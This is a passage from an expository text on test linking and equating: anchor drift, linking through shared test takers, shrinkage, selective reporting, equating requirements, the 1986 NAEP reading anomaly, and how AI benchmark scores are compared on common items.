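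*Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (Stocking and Lord, 1982) compared the curve method with mean-sigma on twelve administrations of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Both methods worked well on the verbal sections and on most of the mathematical ones. Where mean-sigma gave poor results, the curve method did better, especially for the item discriminations.

A more recent simulation suggests that the averaging method matters too. In *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, van der Linden and Barrett (2015) generated answers from two groups of 10,000 test takers, with 20 anchors whose true parameters were identical in both groups. The two calibrations disagreed widely, as expected. The first anchor had a difficulty of −0.84 in one and −1.73 in the other. Each anchor implies a value of A and a value of B, and the 20 values of A ranged from 1.11 to 1.50. Van der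 Linden and Barrett averaged the values of each, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The standard error of B was 0.023, compared with 0.084 for mean-sigma. Their weighted estimates were stable after about five anchors.

### A link with three anchors

Take three anchors with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 on scale X and 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 on scale Y. The standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.653, so A = 1.25. The means are 0 and 1, so B = −1.25. The link is

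θX = 1.25 θY − 1.25

and a system with an ability of 1.4 on scale Y has an ability of 0.5 on scale X.

Suppose the last anchor item drifts, so that its difficulty on Y is 2.6 instead of 1.8. This could happen if someone changed the wording, or if the scoring program began to reject a correct answer format. The mean anchor difficulty on Y rises to 1.27 and the standard deviation to 0.998. A becomes 0.82 and B becomes −1.04, so the same system, still at 1.4 on scale Y, falls to about 0.1 on scale X. If another system tested on X has an ability of 0.3, the ranking of the two reverses because of an item that may have had nothing to do with either result.

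The error isn't a simple shift, because the drift changes the unit as well as the zero:

| Ability on scale Y | On X, sound anchors | On X, last anchor drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.25 | −1.04 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3.0 | 2.50 | 1.42 |

The strongest system's ability estimate falls by more than a logit, and the weakest system's rises. A method that set the unit from the anchors' discriminations, assuming they had not changed, would keep A at 1.25 and lower every system's estimate by 0.33.

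Choosing the anchor furthest from the fitted line would identify the wrong item here. With the drifted link, the three anchors from Y land on X at −0.87, −0.22 and 1.09 instead of −1, 0 and 1. The middle anchor fits worst, although it is sound, and the third fits best, although it is the one that drifted. The drifted item has pulled the line towards itself, and three points are too few to show this.

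This is why practitioners want more anchors. Cook and Eignor's rule of thumb is that the anchors should be at least 20% as long as the whole test and should resemble it in content and statistical properties. *Equating and linking tests*, in the manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, describes at least five anchors as preferable, spread over the range of difficulty. It calls one anchor too fragile and three acceptable, but with the concern that one or two of them might malfunction. With 20 anchors, a drift of 0.8 in one of them moves the mean by 0.04.

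More anchors don't help if they all drift together. Suppose every shared question leaked into the training data of the systems in the second calibration and became 0.8 logits easier for all of them. The anchors would still line up perfectly, and the link would overestimate those systems' ability on other questions by 0.8 logits. Methods for detecting drift would miss this shift because they detect items that move relative to other items.

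### Linking through shared test takers

Shared test takers can link the two scales, just as shared items can. If some test takers have taken both tests, their abilities on the two scales must be related by the same A and B. Two are enough in principle, as long as their abilities differ. Systems with abilities of 0.6 and 2.2 on scale Y and −0.5 and 1.5 on scale X give A = 2.0/1.6 = 1.25 and B = −0.5 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −1.25, the same link as in the example. One shared test taker is not enough, because a single point does not determine the slope of a line.

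*Common person equating with the Rasch model* (1985) used shared test takers to put 14 forms of a reading test on one scale, although no two forms had an item in common. Comparing item difficulties and comparing people's abilities gave results that were equivalent for practical purposes. Shared test takers can also be used to check the assumption of a single trait. If two tests measure the same thing, the people who took both should keep their relative positions, apart from measurement error. Shared items can't be used for this check because their difficulties may agree perfectly across the two tests even when the remaining items measure different things.

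This design suits AI evaluation because a model with fixed weights can take any number of benchmarks without fatigue or practice effects. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, depends on models that have taken more than one of them. But the anchor is the whole system, including the prompt, the tools and the time limit. If any of these differ between two benchmarks, the anchor may have drifted, just as an item can.

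Measurement error causes more trouble here than with items. An item's difficulty is usually estimated from the answers of hundreds or thousands of people, whereas a person's ability may be estimated from only thirty questions. Kumagai and Noguchi (2012), in *Estimation of Equating Coefficients Using Estimated Population Distribution in Common Examinees Designs*, warn that mean-sigma can go wrong because measurement error adds to the spread of the ability estimates. If the true standard deviation is 1 on both scales, but the standard error is 0.3 on X and 0.8 on Y, the estimates will have standard deviations of about 1.04 and 1.28. Mean-sigma then gives A = 0.82 where the true value is 1, and adding more test takers does not reduce this error in A. The tester has to subtract the error variance first or calibrate both tests together.

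### Why the link is a straight line

So far the link has been linear. The usual reason is that ability has no natural zero or unit, so two calibrations can differ only in the zero and unit they use, which is a linear change. Van der Linden and Barrett think this reasoning is backwards, because it starts from a belief about what kind of scale ability has and leaves out a, b and c, which are in the model along with θ. The algebra with A and B proves that linear changes leave every probability of success unchanged, but not that they are the only changes that do.

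They start instead from what the data can determine, which is the probabilities. Whatever numbers two calibrations use, they must imply the same chance of success for the same test taker on the same item. Leave guessing aside and mark the second calibration with a star. Then for any shared item

a\*(θ\* − b\*) = a(θ − b)

and solving for θ\* gives

θ\* = (a/a\*)θ + b\* − (a/a\*)b

which is a straight line in θ, with A = a/a\* and B = b\* − Ab. The linear link therefore follows from the shape of the logistic curve, and we need no prior view about zeros and units. The formula also shows that one shared item would be enough if we knew its parameters exactly.

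With guessing the matter is less tidy. Van der Linden and Barrett conclude that c is the same in both calibrations and that the link stays linear. Their proof treats each parameter as a function of the same parameter in the other calibration, so that the new c depends on the old c and on nothing else. But they also report a result by the psychometrician Gunter Maris that breaks this pattern. If all items have a discrimination of 1 and each has a guessing floor, the chance of success can be written as

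P = (exp(θ) + c exp(b)) / (exp(θ) + exp(b))

If we add a small constant k to exp(θ) for every test taker and subtract it from both exp(b) and c exp(b) for every item, P does not change. But the new ability is ln(exp(θ) + k), which is not a linear function of the old one. With k = 0.1, abilities of −2, 0 and 2 become −1.45, 0.10 and 2.01. An item with b = 0 and c = 0.25 now has b = −0.11 and c = 0.17, and the test taker whose ability was −2 still has a 34% chance of answering it correctly.

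The order of the test takers stays the same, but the lower end of the scale stretches or shrinks depending on where we start. Van der Linden and Barrett say nobody yet knows whether c has the same problem in the full model, where discriminations are unequal. In practice, testers assume that ability is normally distributed in the calibration sample. Long experience suggests that this assumption is enough to determine the numbers, though nobody has proved it. So for weak test takers on multiple-choice items, a linear link depends partly on that assumption.

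### How a prior makes the item set matter

Ability estimates can depend on which items a test taker answered even when the model is true, the calibration is perfect and the link is exact.

One cause is the prior that many programs use to keep the estimate for a perfect score finite. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is roughly the maximum likelihood estimate multiplied by

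I / (I + 1)

where I is the information from the items. System A had 16 units of information and an estimate of 1.00, so the prior lowers it only to about 0.94. If A had answered ten such items instead of a hundred, with the same 80% correct, its estimate would be 0.64. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean *shrinkage*. It reduces the average error over many test takers, and for that purpose it is a sensible thing to do.

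For comparing two test takers on different items it can be a disaster, because the pull depends on the test. Consider three results, each from 20 Rasch items:

| True ability | Difficulty of items | Number right | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.66 |
| 2.0 | −2.0 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.25 |

The first two rows could be the same system. On the easy items, it gets a perfect score about 70% of the time, but no score on that test can give it an estimate above 0.97. The system in the third row is half a logit weaker but gets a higher estimate, because it took a test better suited to its ability.

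The item response model has not failed here, and more careful calibration would not help. The standard error does indicate the problem, since it is about 0.7 for the perfect score on easy items and 0.4 for the first row, but a league table that prints only the estimates leaves this out. Maximum likelihood avoids the pull, and its infinite estimate for a perfect score at least reflects how little we can learn about the upper limit from a test that was too easy. The practical remedy is to give the strong system some harder items.

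### Missing results

The other cause is selective reporting. Item response theory works well with only some kinds of gaps in the table of answers.

Picking items by their known difficulty does no harm. An adaptive test can even pick each item based on earlier answers, giving a harder one after a correct answer. The likelihood already accounts for the answers that guided the choice, because they are all in the record. Choosing whether to report an answer based on the answer itself does cause harm.

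Suppose a system's true ability is 1.0, and its developer runs it on five equally informative sets of items, each giving a maximum likelihood estimate with a standard error of about 0.3. Each estimate would be right on average, but if the developer publishes only the highest, the published estimate will average about 1.35. Its stated standard error will still be about 0.3, and the published answers may fit the model well. Readers who saw the other four results could tell that the published one was lucky, but the likelihood is computed only from the published answers, so it doesn't account for the selection.

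Selective reporting also biases the calibration. If developers tend to publish only the benchmark results they are pleased with, the benchmark's items will look easier than they are. An AI system with an ordinary reported result on that benchmark will then get an ability estimate that is too low, because the same score indicates less ability when the items are easier. The error can spread through shared items or shared test takers to benchmarks with complete reporting.

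A statistician can correct for this selection if the rule is known. If a developer publishes the best result from five item sets, the statistician can calculate the probability that the highest of five results would look like the published one, and estimate ability from that. But the developer has to disclose that there were five sets. Without that disclosure, it is safer to fix the item sets before running the system and publish the results whatever they are.

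## The equating view: comparability depends on the tests, the population and the use

The Rasch school and its critics disagree about which model to use, but both rely on a model to make results from different items comparable. The American measurement researchers Robert Mislevy, Robert Linn, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland hold that no model can make two tests comparable unless both were built to measure the same thing equally well. Even then, the comparison may hold for one group of test takers or one use of the scores and fail for another. In *Linking Educational Assessments*, Mislevy (1992) warned that statistical methods cannot make all tests comparable.

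Policy makers, school authorities or professional bodies usually decide what educational tests measure (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). A tester whose geometry items misfit a model therefore can't simply drop them, as a Rasch analyst might. But the tester can write a second form with the same proportions of algebra and geometry, and check whether scores on the two forms are interchangeable. The forms don't need to measure a single trait. Two forms with 70 algebra and 30 geometry items each can be interchangeable even if algebra and geometry are quite separate abilities.

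### Five requirements for equating

Equating is the strictest form of linking, and it allows people to use scores from two tests interchangeably. Dorans and Holland (2000) list five requirements for it in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*.

The tests must measure the *same construct*, meaning the same knowledge or skill. A formula can convert reading scores into mathematics scores, but the converted scores would not measure a pupil's ability in mathematics.

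The two tests must have *equal reliability*, so that random error affects both scores equally. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and a candidate has a 50% chance on every item. This candidate passes a ten-item test 38% of the time and a hundred-item test 3% of the time. A candidate with a 70% chance on every item passes the short test 85% of the time and the long one 99% of the time. The weaker candidate is therefore better off with the short, less reliable test, and the stronger candidate with the long one. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes the weaker candidate's choice of the short test as part of the "lore of equating".

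*Symmetry* means that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score, as it does with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Regression, the usual method of predicting one score from another, fails this requirement. If both tests have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores correlate at 0.8, regression predicts 66 on Y from a score of 70 on X, but predicts 62.8 on X from a score of 66 on Y.

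*Equity* means that test takers of every ability should be indifferent between the two forms. Two forms can be equally reliable across the whole population and still fail this requirement, because one might measure most precisely near the middle of the scale and the other near the top. A candidate whose ability is just above the threshold for a prize would have a better chance of winning it on the form that is more precise at that level.

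Finally, *population invariance* means that the link should be the same whichever group of test takers we use to calculate it. Suppose form X has 70 algebra and 30 geometry items, and form Y has 30 algebra and 70 geometry. Pupils in one school system get 60% of both kinds right, so they average 60 on each form. Pupils in another system get 60% of the algebra and 70% of the geometry right, so they average 63 on X and 67 on Y. If the spread of scores is the same on both forms and in both systems, the link from X to Y leaves scores unchanged in the first system and adds four points in the second. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans, Lin and colleagues, 2014) gives equations for how such links depend on the correlation between the underlying abilities and on how similar the two tests are in content.

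### Lord's result: equating is impossible or unnecessary

In 1980 Frederic Lord proved that real tests almost never satisfy equity, by which he meant that, at every ability, converted scores from test X must have the same distribution as scores on test Y. Unless both tests are free of random error, they can meet this requirement only if they are strictly parallel, meaning that at every ability each score has the same probability on both tests. Scores on strictly parallel tests are already interchangeable, so they don't need equating.

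The reason is easiest to see when the score is the number of correct answers. If both forms have n items, each has n + 1 possible scores, so a conversion that keeps the scores in order has to pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on. (If the forms have different lengths, the possible scores cannot even pair up.) Every total must therefore be equally likely on both forms. Let P₁ to Pₙ be a test taker's chances of success on the items of X. The probabilities of the totals are the coefficients of the powers of t in

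(1 − P₁ + P₁t)(1 − P₂ + P₂t) … (1 − Pₙ + Pₙt)

and only one set of chances produces a given set of coefficients. The items of Y must therefore have the same chances of success as the items of X, at this ability and at every other. With the smooth curves of item response theory, every item on X needs a twin on Y with the same curve.

Suppose two test forms, X and Y, each have two Rasch items. Both items on X have difficulty 0, while those on Y have difficulties −1 and 1. Someone of ability 0 gets one item right on average on either form, but gets both right 25% of the time on X and 20% on Y. If a prize requires two correct answers, this person should choose X, even though the Rasch model holds exactly, the calibration is perfect and there is only one trait. Invariance as described in the earlier sections is therefore not enough to make scores interchangeable.

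Practitioners mostly treat equity as an ideal. They write the forms to the same detailed specification to keep the differences small, then equate to remove what they can of the rest. Some also weaken the requirement, asking only that a test taker's expected score be the same on both forms after conversion. In the example, the expected scores agree exactly at ability 0 and differ by 0.08 of an item at ability 1, a difference few people would worry about. Wim van der Linden has proposed using a different conversion at each ability. This addresses the problem directly, but the tester has to estimate the ability first, and two people with the same raw score may receive different converted scores.

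Another response is to compare ability estimates and state their errors without calling the scores interchangeable, as in the worked comparison of Systems A and B. This is consistent with Lord's result.

### What the weaker links allow

When tests fail the requirements for equating, testers can still link them for narrower purposes. The terminology varies somewhat between authors, but the main kinds are these:

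| Kind of link | Typical case | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Same content, but different length, reliability or level | Comparing positions on one scale, with different margins of error |
| Concordance | Similar content, different specifications, one population | Finding scores that are equally high in that population |
| Projection | Any two tests that one group has taken | Predicting results on one test for similar people |
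| Moderation | Different tests and different groups | Very general comparisons of standing |

The same calculation can have different names, depending on the tests and the purpose. For example, matching scores at equal percentiles gives an equating if the tests are two forms of one examination, and a concordance if they are the SAT and the ACT. Colleges that accept both can use a concordance to find the ACT score at the same percentile as a given SAT score, but a student with one score would not necessarily have got the other. Item response theory is a common tool for calibration, and AI capability indices use similar methods on benchmarks that often have quite different specifications.

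Scores on a common scale may be comparable only in a limited sense, as the SAT shows. Holland recounts in *A Framework and History for Score Linking* that the verbal and mathematical scales were reset to have the same distribution among students tested in 1990. A student whose mathematics score is higher than their verbal score did better in mathematics, relative to those students. But the common scale does not turn a mathematics score into a measure of verbal skill. Even the relative comparison becomes less accurate as new students differ more from those of 1990.

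Projection does not assume that the tests measure the same thing, and it needs only a group of people who took both. When Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, 596 pupils took both the old and the new eighth-grade mathematics tests, and their scores correlated at 0.81. Even so, the error in predicting one pupil's score has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81²), or 0.59 of the standard deviation of the scores, so a 95% interval is about 2.3 standard deviations wide. Averages are easier to predict because individual errors partly cancel out. When the state compared predictions with the next year's results, the two agreed well for Virginia as a whole, though districts varied substantially.

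Moderation can match score distributions (*statistical moderation*) or rely on judges (*social moderation*). In Iowa, judges used the achievement levels of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to set standards on the state's usual test. The two tests gave different classifications for at least two thirds of pupils at the advanced level.

### Measuring how far a link depends on the population

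Testers can run equating methods on any two sets of scores, and Dorans and Holland worried that the data rarely warn them when they shouldn't. Their remedy is to calculate the link separately for different groups and see how much it changes. At a score of x on test X, their measure is

RMSD(x) = √(Σ wⱼ(eⱼ(x) − e(x))²) / σ

Here e(x) is the score on Y that the whole population's link gives for x, and eⱼ(x) is the score that group j's own link gives. wⱼ is group j's share of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of Y scores in the whole population. A second version averages the squared differences over everyone's scores on X before taking the square root, which gives one number for the whole test.

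Suppose the two school systems in the algebra and geometry example are equally large, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 within each. The average score on X is then 61.5. One system's link converts this to 61.5 and the other's to 65.5, while the joint link converts it to 63.5, two points from each. Dividing this difference by the overall standard deviation of Y, 10.6, gives an RMSD of 0.19.

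How large a difference is acceptable depends on the use. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) uses a threshold of half a reported score point, from earlier work by Dorans and Miriam Feigenbaum. The two-point difference in the example is clearly too large.

However, the weights can hide large errors for small groups. If the system with stronger geometry had only 1% of the pupils, the root-mean-square difference would be 0.4 points, below the half-point threshold, even though the joint link would misplace that system's pupils by almost four points. Detecting such an error requires checking the small group's own link, which is impossible if the data do not identify the group.

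When the groups' links are parallel lines, Dorans and Holland show that their measure depends only on the groups' average scores in standard deviation units. If one group leads another by 0.3 standard deviations on both tests, the link is the same for both groups. If it leads on only one of the tests, the link depends on the group.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Even repeating old questions may not keep a test the same. NAEP tests national samples of American pupils. In 1986, its reading results for 9- and 17-year-olds were far below those of 1984, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials did not believe the drop because other subjects looked normal and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline in reading. The officials considered many explanations, including the explosion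 of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing, but found no cause and delayed publication.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the assessment process but could not estimate their effects from the data they had.

The US Education Department also appointed a panel, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), the panel found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and included more background questions. Scores were also more spread out, and the panel thought that the changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard, believed instead that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might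 have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Haertel answered that curricula do not change that fast.

To settle the matter, NAEP gave pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 versions in 1988. A difference between the versions in the same year could not come from a change in the nation's reading. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that the large declines probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, according to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Average reading had fallen slightly at all three ages and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. So Chall may have been right that there was some real decline, but a lasting change in teaching would not explain such a quick recovery. The researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP left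 those results out of its trend report.

No single change was large enough to cause the anomaly, but several very small effects added up, according to the National Research Council. If a new context makes every repeated (anchor) question harder, pupils appear to have become weaker. *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, connects the anomaly to local independence, the model's assumption that an item's position, its neighbours and the time limits do not affect the answers. They always do to some extent, and these effects are easy to confuse with the small changes that NAEP wants to measure.

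Zwick and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." After the 1986 round, NAEP had already separated its main assessment, which can change as teaching changes, from a long-term trend assessment that keeps the same booklets and procedures. The trend assessment continues, and K-12 Dive has reported results from its 2025 round.

But keeping the questions the same does not fully solve the problem either. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, cites a science item about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The item became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news more often, so pupils had not necessarily become better at science.

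### Uncommon Measures

The largest study of whether statistics could connect existing tests began with a political dispute. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking the tests that schools already used instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could connect state and commercial tests with each other and with NAEP. Holland chaired the committee that answered the question.

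Its 1999 report, *Uncommon Measures*, concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' scores from all these tests on the NAEP scale. The committee also found that linking fewer tests at a time helps only if the tests are very similar. Under limited conditions, a link between two tests might support some interpretations of the scores, but differences in content, format, margin of error, use or consequences could make others misleading.

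The Anchor Test Study was one encouraging precedent. In the early 1970s, it linked eight tests that made up almost 90% of the reading tests used in the states. It cost a million dollars and involved about 200,000 pupils in the norming phase alone. It found that tests with similar content could be linked with reasonable accuracy, and that the relationships between them were similar for boys and girls, though not for different racial groups. By the time the study came out, changes in the tests had made its tables obsolete.

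Later links were less successful, especially for individual scores. In North Carolina, researchers gave 2,824 pupils items from both the state mathematics test and NAEP. Their link predicted statewide results with modest error, but different ethnic groups needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A study in four other states found that the 95% intervals for individual pupils were almost two standard deviations wide. For a pupil whose best estimate is average, that interval runs from about the 16th to the 84th percentile. The links also differed by minority status and school district, and larger samples would not remove those differences.

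A statistically precise link between two tests may still be misleading if people take the tests with different motives. In 1992, 8,239 applicants for military service took both the armed forces' aptitude test and a NAEP survey. The link seemed very precise, with differences of about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew that nothing depended on the NAEP survey, so they may not have tried as hard on it, and the link may have underestimated their mathematics ability.

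Attaching consequences to test scores can also make a good link go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved more on the state tests than on NAEP, apparently because teaching moved closer to what the state tested. A link made in the first year would then overpredict NAEP results in later years.

The committee's case is therefore strong against converting individual scores but weaker against comparing state averages, since some of these links predicted those averages well. Its verdict was about American tests of the 1990s, but the National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) judged that the central challenges Mislevy had described in 1992 remained.

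### The Rasch school's criticism

Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, attacked both Dorans and Holland's article and *Uncommon Measures* for ignoring the theory of measurement. The weight of apples in a supermarket does not depend on the brand of scale, and Fisher thinks measured ability should not depend on the test either. If a link changes between groups, Fisher argues, some of the people or items do not belong to the variable, and the tester should find them and, if necessary, measure something else separately.

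Fisher rightly questions Dorans and Holland's claim that two forms written to the same specification satisfy the same-construct requirement by definition. An author may intend an item to measure reasoning but write one that mostly measures reading, so someone still has to check the answers to see what the items measure. Fisher also calls equal reliability a convenience rather than a requirement, which is reasonable when people compare ability estimates and take the standard errors into account. It is less reasonable when people apply a pass mark without considering those errors, as with the candidate who had a 38% chance of passing one test and a 3% chance of passing the other.

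The disagreement about whether the data contain warnings is harder to settle. Fisher replies to Dorans and Holland that Rasch analysts have plenty of warnings, such as fit statistics and plots of item difficulties from different samples. But these checks can miss a drift that all the items share, so they might not have revealed the 1986 problem, which NAEP had to run a new experiment to investigate.

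Fisher expected the negative findings because the committee had neglected measurement theory, and points out that the report's 13-page glossary has no entries for invariance, sufficiency or unidimensionality. But Congress had asked about existing tests, and a better theory would not have changed their content. Fisher proposes instead a system of common units for abilities, comparable to the metric system, which might take decades or even centuries to build. It would also require agreement on what to test, and many Americans want states and school districts to decide that.

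## The common-test view: compare systems on the same items and assume no trait

The simplest way to handle items of different difficulty is to give every test taker the same ones. If two AI systems attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, neither has an easier test, and nobody needs to estimate how hard each task is. Supporters of this fourth view assume no latent trait such as θ. They compare the systems' expected scores on a defined population of tasks, whatever mixture of skills those tasks require.

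### What the score estimates

A percentage on a benchmark can describe how well a system does on the benchmark's particular items or how well it would do on items of that kind. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

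*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false items right and model B gets 52. If each model always gives the same answer to the same item, B is certainly two points better on these items. But A's score would vary across other sets of 100 similar items, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that B would also score higher on a new set.

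To estimate generalized accuracy, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from an infinite, unseen population. If x is a system's chance of success on an item, the quantity to estimate is

μ = E[x]

which is the average chance of success over the whole population. With n independent items and a proportion p right, the estimate of μ is p, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). No common trait is necessary. If half the population is programming and half is history, μ is the average of the two success rates, even if the two skills are unrelated.

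The standard error depends on the assumption that the items are a random sample from a population of tasks. This is the weak point, because benchmark developers rarely draw items at random from a list of all the relevant tasks. They collect or write what they can.

When items come in groups, the standard error needs a correction, but this does not require a trait either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points before allowing for the groups and 1.34 points after.

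### The gain from common items

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 500 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 290 | 60 | 350 |
| A wrong | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

A scores 70% and B scores 66%. If we knew only these two percentages, we would have to treat the results as unrelated and add their variances:

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) = 0.029

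The 4-point lead then has a standard error of about 2.9 points and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 9.8. With the full table we can subtract B's result from A's on each item. The difference is 1 on 60 items, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 400, so the standard error is

√((100/500 − 0.04²)/500) = 0.020

or about 2.0 points, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9. To get the same precision from separate random samples, each system would have to answer about 1,100 items.

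The lead depends only on the 100 items that exactly one system solved. The Rasch model uses the same counts. If the model held here, the odds of 60 to 40 would mean that A is ln(1.5), or 0.41 logits, more able than B. The common-test comparison gives only the 4-point lead, not a difference in logits.

Pairing helps when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without it. Correcting for the number of comparisons mattered more, since only three of those five gaps remained significant. If A and B in the example were two of six systems,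 A's lead would have to be about 2.9 standard errors to be significant, and it is only two.

The gain can be larger when testers also run each item several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest gap an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

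### Equal conditions

Using the same items is not enough for a fair comparison if the systems work under different conditions. AI agents, for example, run inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, point out that the effect of a condition cancels out of a comparison only if that condition has the same weight for every system. Even then, a shared scaffold may suit one model better than another.

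Whether this matters depends on what is being compared. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of a ranking of models as

V / (V + Vₜ/nₜ + Vₛ/nₛ + Vₑ/(nₜnₛ))

where V is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, Vₜ is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, Vₛ is the same for scaffolds, and Vₑ is what remains. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are nₜ and nₛ. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves Vₛ/nₛ unchanged.

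On nine agent benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. The lowest was for Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation test with only two scaffolds, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. A common test can therefore rank the systems that took it quite precisely and still be poor evidence about which model is better.

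### Random subsets and chosen ones

Miller notes that an analyst can test the difference between two systems' scores even if each system answered a different random subset of the same item pool. One subset may happen to be easier, but the unpaired standard error allows for that.

Suppose half the items in a large pool are easy and half are hard. A succeeds on 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, and B on 86% and 46%, so their expected scores on the pool are again 70% and 66%. If each system answers a separate random sample of 500 items, the expected gap is still 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points.

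If B's developer picks 400 easy items and 100 hard ones, B's expected score rises to 78%, eight points above A's. Adding more items in the same proportions would shrink the standard error without removing this error, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

If the developer chose items at random within each kind, and everyone knows which items are easy and which are hard, then averaging B's results separately for each kind and weighting the two averages equally brings the expected score back to 66%. This is impossible if B attempted no hard items. Its results on them must then be predicted, which requires a model of how success on easy items relates to success on hard ones.

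### Why a total can be useful without a trait

Many psychometricians regard the number of correct answers as a crude substitute for an estimate of θ. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) defend this count on two grounds.

Classical test theory does not require the items on a test to have anything in common. Each item could measure a different attribute, and the total would still have a true score and a reliability. The total's usefulness depends on how well it predicts events that matter in practice.

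The other applies when there is a single trait after all. In 1988 the psychometrician David Grayson proved that the total score then orders people correctly, apart from random error, under the weak conditions that answers are locally independent and the chance of success on each item never falls as ability rises. The curves relating ability to the chance of success can otherwise have any shape, and nobody has to estimate them.

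The two items with crossing curves from the discussion of the Rasch view show how this works. One has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and the other has a = 2 and b = 0.5. Suppose half the test takers have an ability of −1 and half have an ability of 2. The abler half make up 2% of those with no correct answers, 43% of those with one and 97% of those with two. Average ability therefore rises with the total score even though the curves cross.

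The total also discards information. Of the people who solved only the second item, 90% belong to the more able half, compared with 9% of those who solved only the first. The two-parameter model would separate these groups if it is true and its parameters are well estimated. Sijtsma and colleagues restrict their defence to tests in which everyone receives the same items and leave out equating and adaptive testing.

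### Is invariance necessary for comparing groups?

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke go further and deny that comparing groups requires measurement invariance. They still use latent variables and fit single-factor models, but they see a failure of invariance as an interaction between items and groups, meaning that one group's advantage is larger on some items than on others. An average advantage still exists, just as a medicine can have an average effect even though it helps some patients more than others.

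One country might lead another by 0.3 logits on four items and by 1.3 on a fifth, for an average lead of 0.5. Analysts who look for partial invariance would treat the fifth item as an outlier and report 0.3. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that the answers cannot determine which figure is right, because each follows from an assumption about the differences between items. Dropping the fifth item makes sense if it has a translation error, but changes what the test measures if the item belongs to the subject and one country teaches it better.

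They also object to discarding items separately for each pair of groups, because Germany and Poland may then be compared on one set of items and Austria and Poland on another, which the invariance requirement was supposed to prevent. When the test is fixed, they argue, it does not matter that invariance would make results independent of the choice of items.

That reply is convincing for a questionnaire that everyone has agreed to use, but less so when the items represent a larger population of items. If one developer has trained a system on the benchmark's questions, the average gap between systems on those questions is still well defined, but it poorly estimates the gap on new ones. Invariance between language models cannot be assumed, so someone still has to find out why an item favours one of them. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that items need to be equivalent in some sense, such as being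 accurately translated, but they think this should mostly be judged from the items' content.

### The price of a common test

If we assume no trait, the result of a comparison depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted. Suppose system A solves 80% of programming tasks and 50% of history tasks, while system B solves 65% and 70%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 67.5% to 65%. A scores higher if programming has more than about 57% of the weight. Neither result is a mistake, and the data cannot determine the right weight. An index that combines whole benchmarks also requires a choice of weights, and Goldstein wanted educators to make that choice openly.

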